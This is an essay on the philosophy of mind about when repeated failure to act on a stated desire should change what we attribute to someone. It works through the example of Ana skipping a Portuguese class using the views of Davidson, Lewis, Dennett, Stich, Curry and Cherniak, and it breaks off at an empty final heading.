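# When Repeated Failure to Act on Stated Desires Should Change What We Say Someone Believes and Wants

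## What an interpreter does when words and actions part

People usually explain and predict what someone does by citing what the person wants and believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party. Anyone who knows both facts will expect Jay to stay away. Philosophers call states such as believing, wanting, hoping and intending "propositional attitudes", or just "attitudes", and each concerns some state of affairs. An interpreter is anyone who works out what a person or system believes and wants from what it says and does. An attribution is an interpreter's claim that someone has a particular attitude.

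Interpreters test the beliefs and desires they attribute to someone against that person's behaviour, mostly without noticing. This gets hard when someone professes a desire, has an obvious way to satisfy it, and repeatedly does nothing. Perhaps she never had the desire, or the interpreter misjudged one of her beliefs, or she is irrational, or talk of belief and desire does not fit her at all. Philosophers disagree about when to draw each conclusion, largely because they disagree about what a belief or a desire is.

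### The belief-desire model

We usually explain an action by saying that the agent wanted E and believed that doing A would bring E about. Donald Davidson gave this pattern its best-known modern form in a 1963 paper. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) describes his view that the reason for which someone acts always consists of a pro-attitude (a broad term that includes wanting and valuing) and a suitable belief, which together cause the action. The causal claim matters because people can have a good reason for doing something and do it for a different one. A man who wants exercise, and knows that walking to work would provide it, may walk only because his car won't start. Some philosophers reject the causal claim and hold that a reason explains an action by showing how it made sense to the agent. The causal view was still dominant in the 2018 version of the Stanford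 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action.

Whatever the right account of causes, attributing beliefs and desires to people helps us predict what they will do. In "A Scandal in Bohemia", Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden in a room. He has Watson throw in a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and watches her run straight to the hiding place. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, points out that the prediction is easy once one knows the set-up, but that it assumes a lot: that the opponent wants to keep the photograph, that she believes fire would destroy it and that smoke means fire, and that she will act accordingly. Pedestrians stake their lives on the same kind of reasoning about what a driver sees and wants when they step into a crosswalk. Cherniak calls an action "apparently appropriate" if, according to the agent's own beliefs, it would tend to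 satisfy the agent's desires. Those beliefs may be false, so running to the photograph was apparently appropriate although there was no fire.

Explanations and predictions of this kind need some general principle to connect attitudes with behaviour. Paul Churchland argued in *Eliminative Materialism* (1981) that everyday life supplies a network of rough common-sense laws linking people's circumstances, inner states and behaviour. The law behind the belief-desire model would be roughly that someone who wants E, and believes that doing A would bring E about, will do A if other things are equal, and most of the difficulty lies in that last condition.

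### Ana and the Tuesday class

Ana says she wants to learn Portuguese. She knows that a free class meets every Tuesday. On Tuesday she stays at home.

An interpreter who took Ana at her word would have expected her to go to the class, so the interpreter must revise some part of their view of her. Her absence doesn't show which part. She might have stayed at home because she wants to learn Portuguese but thinks the class is full, because she knows there are places but wants a quiet evening more, or because she has no interest in Portuguese and merely likes to sound adventurous. Her attendance would also have had several possible explanations. She might have wanted to learn the language, to see a neighbour who never misses a class, or to sit in a heated room because her flat has no heating. Any single act fits many combinations of belief and desire, so an interpreter who is free to adjust the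 beliefs can attribute almost any desire, and one who is free to adjust the desires can attribute almost any belief.

The point came out of a debate about whether psychology could do without mental vocabulary. Logical behaviourists hoped to translate every statement about a mental state into a statement about how someone tends to behave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on behaviourism illustrates the obstacle with an example. Wanting to stay dry will lead someone to carry an umbrella only if she believes it might rain, and believing it might rain will lead her to carry one only if she wants to stay dry. So the behaviour meant to define each state also depends on the other. The entry traces the argument to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, who both published versions in 1957.

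In *Perceiving*, Chisholm tried to build the behaviourist's definition himself. He chose expectation because he took it to be one of the simplest attitudes, and so the most likely to be definable. To expect an event, he proposed, is to be in a bodily state that the event would fulfil, or that its failure to happen would disrupt. He tested this on Jones, who expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. If Jones meets her but takes her for someone else, nothing fulfils his state, so the definition has to mention whom he takes her to be. If he walks into the station believing it is the bus terminal, he may be surprised to find her there, so it also has to mention where he believes he is. If he stays only briefly and doesn't care about his aunt, he may feel neither satisfaction nor surprise, so it has to add that he is looking for her. Even then the reaction may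 not come, if he finds he can satisfy desires "more compelling than that of finding his aunt". Every repair uses a mental term of the sort the definition was meant to replace.

Chisholm made a similar objection to R. B. Braithwaite, who had suggested in 1946 that to believe something is, roughly, to act in ways that would serve one's "springs of action" if the belief were true. This definition still needs a non-mental account of the springs of action. Chisholm added that it also fails for people who rightly believed that the water below Niagara Falls is deep and wished to survive going over the edge, but acted in a way that did not help them survive.

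Ana has said that she wants to learn Portuguese, but saying so is another action that the interpreter has to interpret. To treat her remark as evidence of that desire, the interpreter has to suppose that she meant what the words usually mean and that she wanted to tell the truth, and those suppositions are attributions too. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, made the same point about belief. Explaining belief as a readiness to assent to sentences has difficulty with "dumbness or mendacity", meaning creatures that cannot speak and people who lie. He agreed with Chisholm that the vocabulary of attitudes cannot be explained in other terms. He thought that attributing an attitude was closer to playing a part than to measuring something: the interpreter imagines himself into the other's state of mind and puts into words what would be natural there. He cannot be sure how much of his real self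 to leave behind. If he asks what he would want in Ana's place, he must decide whether to imagine having her shyness, or her long day at work.

Quine took the circle to show that the vocabulary of belief and desire has no scientific basis, though he granted that nobody could manage daily life without it. One could instead take it to show that psychology needs a vocabulary of its own. Quine's doubt applies to everyone equally, however sensibly they behave, whereas the doubt about Ana arises only because she did not go.

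Later philosophers found a way to live with the circle. The technique, which David Lewis presented in 1972 and adapted from Frank Ramsey, is to define all the mental states together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains, one starts by joining the common-sense generalisations about mental states into one long statement, then puts a variable in place of each mental term, and then says that there are states which fill those places. A toy version for Ana would be:

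∃x∃y (reading the notice about the class tends to cause x & hearing Brazilian songs tends to cause y & x and y together tend to cause going to the class)

Here x replaces "the belief that the class meets on Tuesday" and y replaces "the desire to learn Portuguese". No mental words remain, and neither state needs a behaviour unique to it. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role among inputs, other states and behaviour, regard this as the standard reply to the charge of circularity. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use it too, provided they let the variables range over the physical bases of people's dispositions to behave.

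This technique helps define the states, but it does much less to help an interpreter work out which of them someone is in. Even with a perfect definition of the whole set, somebody watching Ana's front door on a Tuesday evening cannot tell which states she is in. To narrow the possibilities, the interpreter has to look at her life over a longer period, including what she does when a friend offers her a lift, whether she owns a Portuguese grammar, and how she spends Wednesday.

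### What might explain her absence

When someone doesn't act on a stated desire, the interpreter must choose between several possible explanations. Each describes a way in which other things were not equal.

- Ana may have a false belief about the means: she knows when the class meets, but thinks that beginners cannot join after the first week.
- She may have a stronger competing desire, as Jones might at the station; Tuesday could be the only evening she has with her daughter.
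- She may lack the ability or the opportunity to go, much as a completely paralysed person can want to move and be unable to.
- The report may have been insincere, or the interpreter may have misunderstood it, if she was being polite to a Brazilian colleague or meant only that it would be nice to know some Portuguese.
- She may be irrational in earnest, with the desire, the knowledge and the free evening all in place, and still not go (whether anyone can act intentionally against her own judgement of what is best is the old problem of weakness of will).
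- She may have no settled attitude, being keen when she talks to travellers and indifferent for the rest of the week.

A false belief, a competing desire or the lack of a bus would explain why Ana doesn't act on her desire to learn Portuguese, and she would still have that desire. If she is insincere, she doesn't have it. If she is irrational, she has both the desire and the relevant belief but fails to act on them. If her attitude is unsettled, the interpreter made an earlier mistake by assuming that there was a definite answer.

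These explanations can also combine. Ana may only mildly want to learn Portuguese, overestimate how hard the class is, and tend to tell people what they like to hear, and none of these alone may be enough to keep her at home. An interpreter who insists on a single explanation may therefore be looking for one that doesn't exist.

### Isolated, repeated and general failure

How much a failure should worry the interpreter depends on how the person otherwise acts. A failure is isolated if it happens only once or a few times and the person's other actions fit the attribution. If Ana has gone to eleven classes and misses the twelfth, nobody concludes that she never wanted to learn. Cherniak observes that if having beliefs and desires required taking every apparently appropriate action, anyone who was ever forgetful or careless would have none. Holmes would have had to regard an occasionally absent-minded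 opponent as having no beliefs or desires, and could not have predicted the opponent's actions.

Repeated failure is failure to act on the same desire on many occasions. Suppose the class has met on forty Tuesdays and Ana has never gone. A cold could explain one absence, but not forty. A mistake about enrolment should have been corrected during a year of conversations with people who attend. A competing desire could outweigh this one every week, but the interpreter would then want to know why she still says she wants to go. The longer the run of absences, the more the interpreter has to appeal to something lasting, such as a standing commitment, a fear of classrooms, or the absence of the desire. The run casts doubt only on the claim that she wants to take the class. The interpreter still explains her other actions as before, such as setting an alarm because she wants to be at work by nine,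 or buying onions because she means to make soup.

Counting the missed Tuesdays can mislead, however, because Ana said she wanted to learn Portuguese, and the class is one way of doing that. If she spends her Wednesdays with a grammar and a dictionary, she is acting on her desire even though she has missed forty classes. Philosophers attribute means-end failure only to someone who does not take a means that she believes *necessary* to an end she wants or intends. Ana's absences meet that condition only if she believes she will not learn without the class, and the interpreter has to establish that belief in the same way as any other. So a record of repeated failure already contains some interpretation, because somebody has decided which desire the occasions belonged to and what would have counted as acting on it.

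General failure is failure across most of an agent's supposed desires and situations. Suppose Ana asks for water and pours it on the floor, complains of the cold and opens the window, says she is late and sits down, and for weeks nothing she does makes any more sense. The interpreter cannot fix this by replacing one desire with another, because the replacement fits her actions no better. Cherniak's argument about prediction applies here. If having certain beliefs and desires did not make a creature more likely to do at least some of the apparently appropriate things, then attributing them would give no reason to expect one action over another, and no behaviour could count against the attribution. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, insists for his own reasons that people are not free to attribute thoughts and wants to thermostats, vending machines and lecterns whenever they like.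 Such talk needs a justification, and general failure removes the usual one.

Repeated failure to act on one desire, however long it lasts, casts doubt on whether someone has beliefs and desires at all only if it spreads to other desires and other kinds of situation. Even after four hundred missed Tuesdays, Ana still sets alarms and buys onions. There is no sharp line where the failure has spread far enough. Some people fall in between, and their conduct makes sense in the kitchen and at work but not when it involves money, family or drink.

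### Five positions

Interpretationists hold that to have an attitude is to be someone whose overall behaviour and circumstances make the most sense if we suppose she has it. They follow a principle of charity, under which an interpreter should find people largely rational and largely right. Cherniak's minimal rationality is a weaker standard. A believer must do some, but not all, of what is appropriate given her beliefs and desires, so Ana can miss many classes and still want to learn Portuguese. On the revealed-preference approach, which comes from economics, an interpreter ranks what people want by what they choose and gives no weight to what they say they want, so Ana's forty evenings at home show that she prefers them to the class. Representationalists take a desire to be an inner state with a content and a certain causal role. Ana could have been in that state on all forty evenings while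 something else kept it from showing. Others think that a person may be somewhere between having an attitude and lacking it, and that "Does Ana want to learn Portuguese?" may have no yes-or-no answer, even for someone who knows everything she has ever said, done and felt.

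## The view that attitudes are whatever makes best overall sense of behaviour

Interpretationists can state their position more exactly by imagining an ideal interpreter. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, does this for belief, and the version for desire would be:

Ana wants E if and only if an ideal interpreter who knew all the relevant facts would attribute to her the desire for E.

The relevant facts can't include Ana's attitudes, or the claim would be trivial. They can include anything else that people ordinarily treat as evidence, including details such as whether her ears redden when a colleague mentions Tuesday. On this view, nobody could have a desire that the ideal interpreter would miss. The interpreter has beliefs of her own, so the definition is not meant to replace mental terms with non-mental ones, and Chisholm's objection to the behaviourists does not apply to it.

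Part of the view's appeal is that it protects ordinary talk of belief and desire from surprises in brain science. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, explains why this mattered to Daniel Dennett. If believing that snow is white meant being in one particular type of brain state, or running one particular program, scientists might discover that the people who supposedly share this belief have no such state or program in common. We would then have to conclude that they don't share the belief. Dennett imagined two robots, Ruth and Sally, that match a woman called Mary. Ruth's inner processes closely copy Mary's, while Sally's reach the same results in a different way. The same beliefs and desires predict what all three will do, and for Dennett that is enough to attribute them to all three.

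Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Dennett developed the best-known versions of this view. They differ over what makes one interpretation better than another, and so over what to say about Ana.

### Davidson on charity

Davidson imagined interpreting a speaker without a dictionary and without knowing anything the speaker believes. Suppose the speaker says "es regnet" whenever it rains. An interpreter would naturally guess that the words mean that it is raining, but she would be assuming that he can tell when it is raining and is inclined to say so. If he might be wrong about the weather every time, the words could just as well mean that the sun is out. So she can't establish what he means first and check his beliefs afterwards. She has to assume from the start that he is mostly right and mostly consistent, and look for meanings and beliefs that fit this assumption. In a line that Lewis (1974)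 quotes in *Radical Interpretation*, Davidson wrote that we look for a theory that finds the other person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". The interpreter can judge what is true or good only by her own standards.

Interpreting anyone at all requires charity in this sense. On Davidson's standard, as Curry (2020) describes it in *Interpretivism and norms*, what someone believes depends on which interpretation makes her most intelligible as a rational agent. Davidson thought that people sometimes act against their own better judgement, and he tried to explain how. But he inferred from the need for charity that an interpreter can find irrationality only where there is a good deal of rationality around it.

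An interpreter who calls Ana irrational for staying at home has to hold that she wants to learn Portuguese, that she believes she won't learn it without the class, and that she has nothing she would rather do that evening. The evidence for each claim comes from other things Ana does that make sense, such as asking a colleague about the teacher or turning down a dinner because it falls on a Tuesday. Without such behaviour, the interpreter would have no reason to think she had a desire she was failing to act on.

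One missed class therefore barely weakens a Davidsonian interpretation on which Ana has the desire. Forty missed classes weaken it more, and the interpreter has to compare the alternatives. If Ana has the desire, she has acted unreasonably forty times. If she lacks it, her evenings make sense, but she has been either lying or mistaken about herself all year, and charity counts against that too. Which of these makes her more intelligible depends on the rest of her life, so Davidson's principle doesn't set a number of absences at which the desire disappears. But if no assignment of beliefs and desires makes much sense of what someone does, there is no best interpretation for her attitudes to consist in, and Davidson would say that she has no beliefs or desires.

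Davidson's view falls between those extremes. He thought the question has a right answer, and Curry reports that he allowed only a harmless kind of indeterminacy, like that between saying water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and saying it freezes at 0 degrees Celsius. On this view, if Ana's sister thinks Ana wants to learn Portuguese and Ana's flatmate thinks she doesn't, at least one of them is wrong.

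### Lewis's six principles

Lewis supposes that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he would move in other circumstances, and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Nobody could be in this position, but Lewis uses it to ask how the physical facts about Karl determine the mental ones. He answers that a correct interpretation has to conform, more or less, to six principles drawn from common sense.

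- Charity: Karl should believe and want what he ought to, in our opinion, with allowance for his evidence and training.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he should share in a convention of speaking truly, so that he wants not to shout his word for "lion" unless a lion is present, and believes that other speakers want the same.
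- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
- Manifestation: his beliefs, as he would put them himself, should normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis states Rationalization in terms of expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome of an action weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. Whatever Karl does at a given moment should have at least as much expected utility, by his own beliefs and desires, as anything else he might have done. Ana's case can be put in a simple inequality. Let *v* be how much she values learning Portuguese, *d* how much she thinks one evening in class would raise her chances of learning it, and *c* how much she values what she would give up by going. Staying at home then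 satisfies the principle if

*d* × *v* ≤ *c*

If Ana was rational each time, her forty absences show that this held forty times, but not that *v* is small. She could value Portuguese highly and still stay at home if she thinks a single class makes little difference or if her evenings at home matter a great deal to her. To infer more about *v*, the interpreter needs Charity. Somebody with Ana's evidence ought to know that classes help people learn languages, and by most people's standards an ordinary evening of television isn't worth much. If *d* is not tiny and *c* is not huge, *v* has to be modest.

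Manifestation allows the interpreter to infer Ana's beliefs from what she would say, unless she has some special reason for deception or secrecy. Lewis stated this principle only for beliefs. He thought there should be a companion principle for desires, but did not see quite how to formulate it. If there is one, Ana's repeated remarks are direct evidence for a large *v*, though Rationalization and Charity together count against it. If there isn't, her remarks show only that she *believes* she wants to learn Portuguese, and the interpreter can account for both what she says and how she spends her evenings by concluding that she is sincere but wrong about herself. Charity counts somewhat against that conclusion too, because after a year of Tuesdays she has had plenty of evidence about what she wants.

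How much Ana's words should count also depends on where the interpreter starts. Lewis describes a procedure, modelled on Davidson's, that starts with what Karl is disposed to say and later uses the rest of his behaviour to revise his desires. Lewis thought this put too much emphasis on language. He preferred to settle Karl's beliefs and desires first, using all his behaviour together, and to treat speech as one more thing Karl does for reasons. Manifestation then becomes redundant. An interpreter who follows this procedure asks what reason Ana had to say that she wanted to learn Portuguese. A wish to learn it and a wish to be truthful would together explain the remark. A wish to seem adventurous would explain it equally well, without giving her a reason to spend her Tuesdays learning Portuguese.

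Because the principles need only hold "more or less", Lewis can treat one missed class as a small flaw in an otherwise good interpretation. Repeated failure may leave no single right answer. Lewis gives the example of a compulsive thief whose confused desires fit no interpretation perfectly, so that several compromises do about equally well. Ana may be in the same position, if one compromise better fits what she says and another better fits how she spends her evenings. Lewis was much less willing to believe that two conflicting interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly, and said that a proof of this would convince him only that somebody had overlooked a principle. If no set of beliefs and desires comes close to fitting Karl, he has none. Lewis took it to be an empirical but extremely well-confirmed fact that nearly all human beings do have a set that fits.

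### Interpreting a whole kind

Lewis later decided that this was the wrong way to treat an exceptional individual. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) compares Karl with a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In normal machines, a certain hardware state amounts to having a particular ten-digit number stored in register 17. A defective machine can enter the same state even if the state doesn't play its usual role in that machine. Lewis says that the defective machine still has the number in its register, because that is what the state is in machines of its type. In the same way, Karl might want fame even though nobody who considered him in isolation would think so. He would only have to be in the state that plays the role of wanting fame in human beings generally.

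Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that this was Lewis's view nearly all along, and that the 1974 paper has misled people about it. Lewis said the paper began as a conversation with Davidson and conceded too much to him. On Elliott's reading, Lewis took beliefs and desires to be real inner states that cause behaviour. The six principles help describe what such states typically do in creatures of a given kind. To learn what Karl desires, an interpreter must then find out which of those states he is in. Elliott also shows how little rationality Lewis required. Lewis used expected utility as an idealised model, and thought common sense credits people with only "a modicum of rationality".

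Ana's forty evenings no longer settle whether she has the desire, even combined with everything else she has done, because Lewis's fuller account links a state to what people in it would do given any evidence they might receive. The interpreter has to consider whether she would go to the class if it moved into her building, or if her firm offered her a job in Lisbon. Even if she wouldn't, she might still have the desire. Elliott distinguishes occasional lapses, in which someone's state fails to have its normal effects, from the rarer case of a person in whom it hardly ever has them, and Ana could be such a person.

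Lewis insisted that such people must be exceptions. If the state never led anybody to take a class or even open a grammar book, there would be no reason to call it a desire to learn a language. So a failure to act rules out the desire altogether only if it is widespread among human beings, and Ana might keep her attitudes even if she poured her drinking water on the floor. But an interpreter who has only her behaviour to go on may then be unable to tell whether she does. According to interpretationism, an observer who knew enough about her conduct and circumstances could tell, so Elliott counts the belief that Lewis was an interpretationist among the myths about him. Byrne also denies that Lewis was an interpretationist, on the ground that Lewis was asking what determines Karl's attitudes, not how anyone would judge them.

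### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, judges interpretations by how well they predict. He describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Taking the physical stance means predicting from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, as when a cook expects a pot left on the burner to boil dry. Taking the design stance means assuming that it has a certain design and will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or a battery. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will do what would serve those desires if those beliefs were true.

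Dennett illustrates the intentional stance with a telephone call. A woman asks her caller whether he is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and suggests that he pick up some wine. A listener can predict that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one with a bottle. A Martian who could calculate the path of every particle might predict the same thing, but would need far more information about traffic, roads and shops. Dennett concludes that the intentional stance picks out real patterns in behaviour, which the Martian would miss if he attended only to particles. On his view, to have beliefs and desires is to be something whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively, and to have a particular belief is for the most predictive interpretation to include it.

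One can apply the strategy to a lectern by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because this interpretation gives us no new predictions. We already knew that it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to match. An interpreter can do the same with Ana. If he maintains that she wants to learn Portuguese, but finds a new reason each week for her absence (the rain, a headache, a long day at work), attributing that desire doesn't help him predict whether she will attend on Tuesdays. It may still be useful if it helps him predict other behaviour, such as her brightening at the mention of Lisbon or buying a phrasebook at the airport.

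Dennett is also wary of taking declared desires at face value, because people often have to say what they want in order to get it, and often can't say it without being more specific than they had been in their own minds. He imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. Ana may have had a vague liking for the idea of travel, or of being good at something, and "I want to learn Portuguese" may have been the closest she could come to saying so. She might then want to keep her word, which would be a different desire from wanting to learn Portuguese.

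In an earlier passage that Stich quotes, Dennett sets out the order in which an interpreter revises after a failed prediction. The interpreter first changes his view of what the person knows or how much she cares about various goals, and only later questions her rationality as a whole. He might explain one absence by supposing that Ana hadn't heard the class was on, but after forty he should lower his estimate of how much she cares about Portuguese. If the intentional stance failed for all her behaviour, he would switch to something like the design stance and look for regularities in her responses without asking whether they are reasonable. He might notice, for example, that she agrees to any invitation more than two days away and cancels when the time comes. Dennett thought people sometimes take roughly this attitude towards the insane.

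Dennett also allowed for intermediate cases. When people seem to deceive themselves or to hold contradictory beliefs, the intentional stance yields no clear and stable interpretation, and he held that there is then no fact about exactly what they believe and want. Ana might be such a case if she sincerely protests that she wants to go but arranges her Tuesdays so that she can't.

### The boy at the lemonade stand

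Stich's main objection is that people don't revise in Dennett's order. When a boy selling lemonade gives him the wrong change, Stich first thinks that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat a customer out of two cents. We often explain people's behaviour by their errors of reasoning, and much of what we say about excuses, blame and absent-mindedness depends on being able to do so. Yet an ideally rational agent makes no such errors. If having beliefs meant fitting the ideal, nobody could coherently describe the boy's mistake. Desires raise the same problem. Stich imagines a man who knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, stares at a bar by the checkout, and buys it. The man plainly has a desire for the chocolate even though that desire is irrational.

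Dennett could respond by relaxing the ideal, so that an agent need make only some of the inferences a perfectly rational agent would make. Cherniak's weaker condition on action relaxes the ideal in a similar way. But Dennett had doubts about drawing a line, which he compared to a chess rule that still counts a game as legal if it contains no more than *k* illegal moves.

In "Making Sense of Ourselves", his reply to Stich in the same volume of the same journal, Dennett denied that by rationality he meant perfect consistency, or believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. He then filled in the details of the lemonade case. The price is 12 cents, the customer hands over a quarter, and the boy gives back a dime and a penny. If the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to look surprised, blush, and hand over two more cents. We expect surprise because we assume he believed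 he had given the right change, and a blush because we assume he didn't want to cheat anyone. So we recognise the mistake as a mistake by treating the boy as largely rational. But if we ask precisely which false belief led him to hand over eleven cents, there may be no answer. Explaining the slip may require the design stance, and an account of how he does arithmetic.

This is a good answer to the charge that Dennett can't describe mistakes. It doesn't answer the point about order, on which Stich seems to be right. When someone makes a familiar error, we consider that they slipped up before we try out strange beliefs and hidden motives. Stich explains this by saying that interpreters compare other people with themselves, not with an ideal. He illustrates the limits of this tolerance for error with Otto, a factory worker whose job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. Otto sees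 the light, remembers the rule, is paying attention, and does nothing. If he says afterwards that it never occurred to him to give the order, nobody will accept this, and people will look for a sinister motive, because they can't imagine themselves failing in that way.

The disagreement over order matters in practice for Ana. Dennett's interpreter considers irrationality last, after lowering his estimate of how much she cares. Stich's interpreter can consider it first if the failure is familiar, and not getting round to an evening class is a very familiar failure. He can therefore go on attributing the desire for longer. But his verdict then depends on what he himself is like, since an interpreter who has never put off anything he meant to do may find Ana as baffling as he finds Otto.

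### Whether everyone interprets by the same standard

Curry thinks interpretationists should accept this dependence on the interpreter. His example is a Catholic parishioner who tells her Bible study group that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing", but attends mass every Sunday and recites the creed. The deacon goes by what she says in the group and concludes that she doesn't believe in the resurrection, while the priest goes by how she takes part in the life of the church and concludes that she does. The deacon and priest agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. Her case is the reverse of Ana's, since she expresses doubt but acts with commitment.

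Davidson would say that either the priest or the deacon is wrong. Curry replies that this assumes a single standard all interpreters ought to meet, and he draws on other researchers' work to argue that there isn't one. Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith argue from ethnographic and experimental studies that culture strongly affects how people learn to understand beliefs. Shannon Spaulding argues that intelligent people with the same evidence often disagree deeply about what others think, partly because they apply more nuanced models to members of their own group. Besides making sense of someone or predicting her, people also attribute attitudes to pass judgement on her, influence her behaviour, and manage what others think of her. Curry concludes that the parishioner believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's model of that belief but not relative to the deacon's, and that neither man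 need be mistaken.

If he is right, two people could know everything about Ana and both be reasonable in disagreeing about whether she wants to learn Portuguese. Her sister might count a year of wistful remarks as enough and say "You want to learn Portuguese, so go", partly to hold her to it. The teacher, who has a waiting list and needs to know who will turn up, might count only attendance. More evidence about Ana wouldn't settle their disagreement, though each could come to understand what the other meant.

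The studies don't support everything Curry concludes from them. They show that people attribute attitudes in different ways and for different reasons, but Davidson and Dennett could accept this and still maintain that some of those ways are better. An attribution made to encourage someone may be useful but false. Curry's stronger argument is that nothing in the practice of attributing beliefs makes one purpose the one that determines whether an attribution is true, and his opponents need to explain why intelligibility or prediction should have that role. He also grants that imitation, teaching and social pressure make most people's models very similar, so disagreements like the one between the priest and the deacon should be uncommon. Ana's sister and her teacher would agree about nearly everyone else on the class list, and if Ana's behaviour made no sense in any part of her life, it wouldn't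 match either one's model of wanting.

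## The view that a believer need only act sensibly some of the time

If only ideally rational agents could have beliefs and desires, nothing we say about what people believe and want would be strictly true, and would be a useful fiction at best. Cherniak thought that philosophers, including Dennett, had ended up with this view by setting the standard of rationality too high. He wanted a standard that real people meet, so that "Ana wants to learn Portuguese" could be strictly true even if Ana forgets things and is sometimes lazy. Herbert Simon made a similar complaint about economics in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he asked for a theory of choice suited to the information and computing power that organisms actually have.

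### Three conditions

Cherniak compares three views of how closely an agent's actions must fit her beliefs and desires.

- The ideal condition: she would undertake every action that is apparently appropriate, given what she believes and wants.
- The null condition: her actions need not fit at all. This follows from what he calls the assent theory, on which someone believes exactly those statements she would affirm.
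- The minimal condition: she would attempt "some, but not necessarily all" of the apparently appropriate actions.

He argues for the minimal condition by eliminating the other two. We can often correctly predict what people will do from what they believe and want, so the right condition has to make that possible.

No finite creature could meet the ideal condition, because even one that could use the resources of the whole galaxy would have limited memory and time. Agents fail partly through carelessness, but also because they must work out which actions are appropriate before they can take them all, and that can be extremely hard. Suppose a woman's life depends on her saying whether Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) follows from axioms of arithmetic that she accepts. An ideal agent would give the right answer, and would find most of mathematics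 trivial. Nobody had settled the conjecture when Cherniak wrote, but people did not conclude that mathematicians failed to believe the axioms.

People cannot be expected even to keep their beliefs consistent. A set of *n* logically independent beliefs can be true or false in 2ⁿ combinations, which for 140 beliefs is about 1.4 × 10⁴². The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports an estimate from Cherniak's later book that a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check that many. It would be irrational for a person to try, because it would leave no time for necessities such as eating.

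Defenders of the ideal condition compare it to the ideal gas laws, which describe real gases well enough although no real gas obeys them exactly. Cherniak replies that the gas laws are close to the truth, while the ideal condition often isn't. When finding the best action requires a hard proof, a real agent may be no more likely to choose it than if she had guessed.

The null condition has the opposite fault, because it doesn't require beliefs and desires to affect action at all. Suppose someone says that she is standing below a dam, that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that she wants to live. Under the null condition, we have no reason to expect her to leave. We can predict almost nothing except what she will say, and nothing else she does could show that we are wrong about what she believes and wants. A version of the condition for desire would imply that Ana wants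 to learn Portuguese because she says so, however many classes she misses.

Eliminating the two extremes leaves the minimal condition, which requires an agent to take some but not all of the appropriate actions. The elimination works, but it proves less than it seems to, because the minimal condition covers everything between the extremes. An agent who takes one appropriate action in a thousand meets it, as does an agent who misses one in a thousand.

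Cherniak also separates what it takes to have beliefs from what it takes to be rational. A rational person makes every inference that is feasible for her and useful to her, while a believer has to make only some of them. Someone can therefore be sensible enough to have attitudes and still deserve criticism for how she acts on them. Anyone who wants to call Ana irrational needs this distinction, because under the ideal condition, any apparent failure to act on a set of beliefs and desires would show that she didn't have that set.

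### The random mover

Imagine a machine that wanders around Ana's town at random and has a one in twenty chance of ending up at the Portuguese class on any given Tuesday. The probability that it attends at least once in *n* weeks is

1 − (19/20)ⁿ

which is about 87% after forty weeks and over 99% after a hundred. Sooner or later, then, the machine will do something that a person who wanted to learn Portuguese would do. It will also do something that a person who wanted to avoid Portuguese would do, or a person who loved standing in the rain. Cherniak saw that a creature moving at random would, given enough time, very probably pass the minimal condition for any set of beliefs and desires one cared to name.

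He therefore adds a requirement of "negative rationality", which says that the agent must not attempt too many actions that are inappropriate given her beliefs and desires. The machine fails this requirement because, besides its rare visits to the class, it makes a great many journeys that make no sense for a keen student. He also notes that the minimal condition covers what an agent would do as well as what she has done. If the class moved across town, someone who wanted to learn would at least sometimes go to the new address, whereas the machine would be as likely as ever to turn up at the old one.

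Cherniak says little about which actions count as inappropriate, and this matters in Ana's case. An evening of television brings her no closer to speaking Portuguese, but it probably satisfies some other desire, so it is hard to call it inappropriate given everything she wants. Her absences show only that she isn't doing much to learn, whereas giving away an unopened dictionary or asking a Brazilian colleague to stick to English would work against the desire she professes.

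### Ten missed classes

Suppose Ana has missed ten classes, but listens to recorded lessons on the bus and gets her colleague to correct the messages she writes in Portuguese. She does some of what is apparently appropriate and very little that isn't. The minimal condition allows us to say that she wants to learn, though an interpreter might still think it unreasonable of her to skip free classes.

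Suppose there were no recordings or messages, and Ana had missed ten classes and done nothing else towards learning, though every few weeks she said how much she would like to learn. Strictly, she would still meet the minimal condition, because it applies to her beliefs and desires as a whole, and she acts on plenty of those when she gets herself to work and cooks dinner. Meeting the condition establishes that she can have desires, but not that she wants to learn.

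To test a single desire, one has to apply Cherniak's argument against the null condition to that desire alone. Wanting to learn Portuguese must make at least one action *A* more likely, where *A* is something Ana believes would help her learn:

P(*A* | she wants to learn) > P(*A* | she doesn't)

Ten idle weeks are compatible with this, since a mildly keen person might let that many go by, particularly if the weeks were busy. But they are much stronger evidence against the desire than ten absences by someone who studies on the bus, because the interpreter has seen the person pass up many different chances, not only one.

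### How much is "some"?

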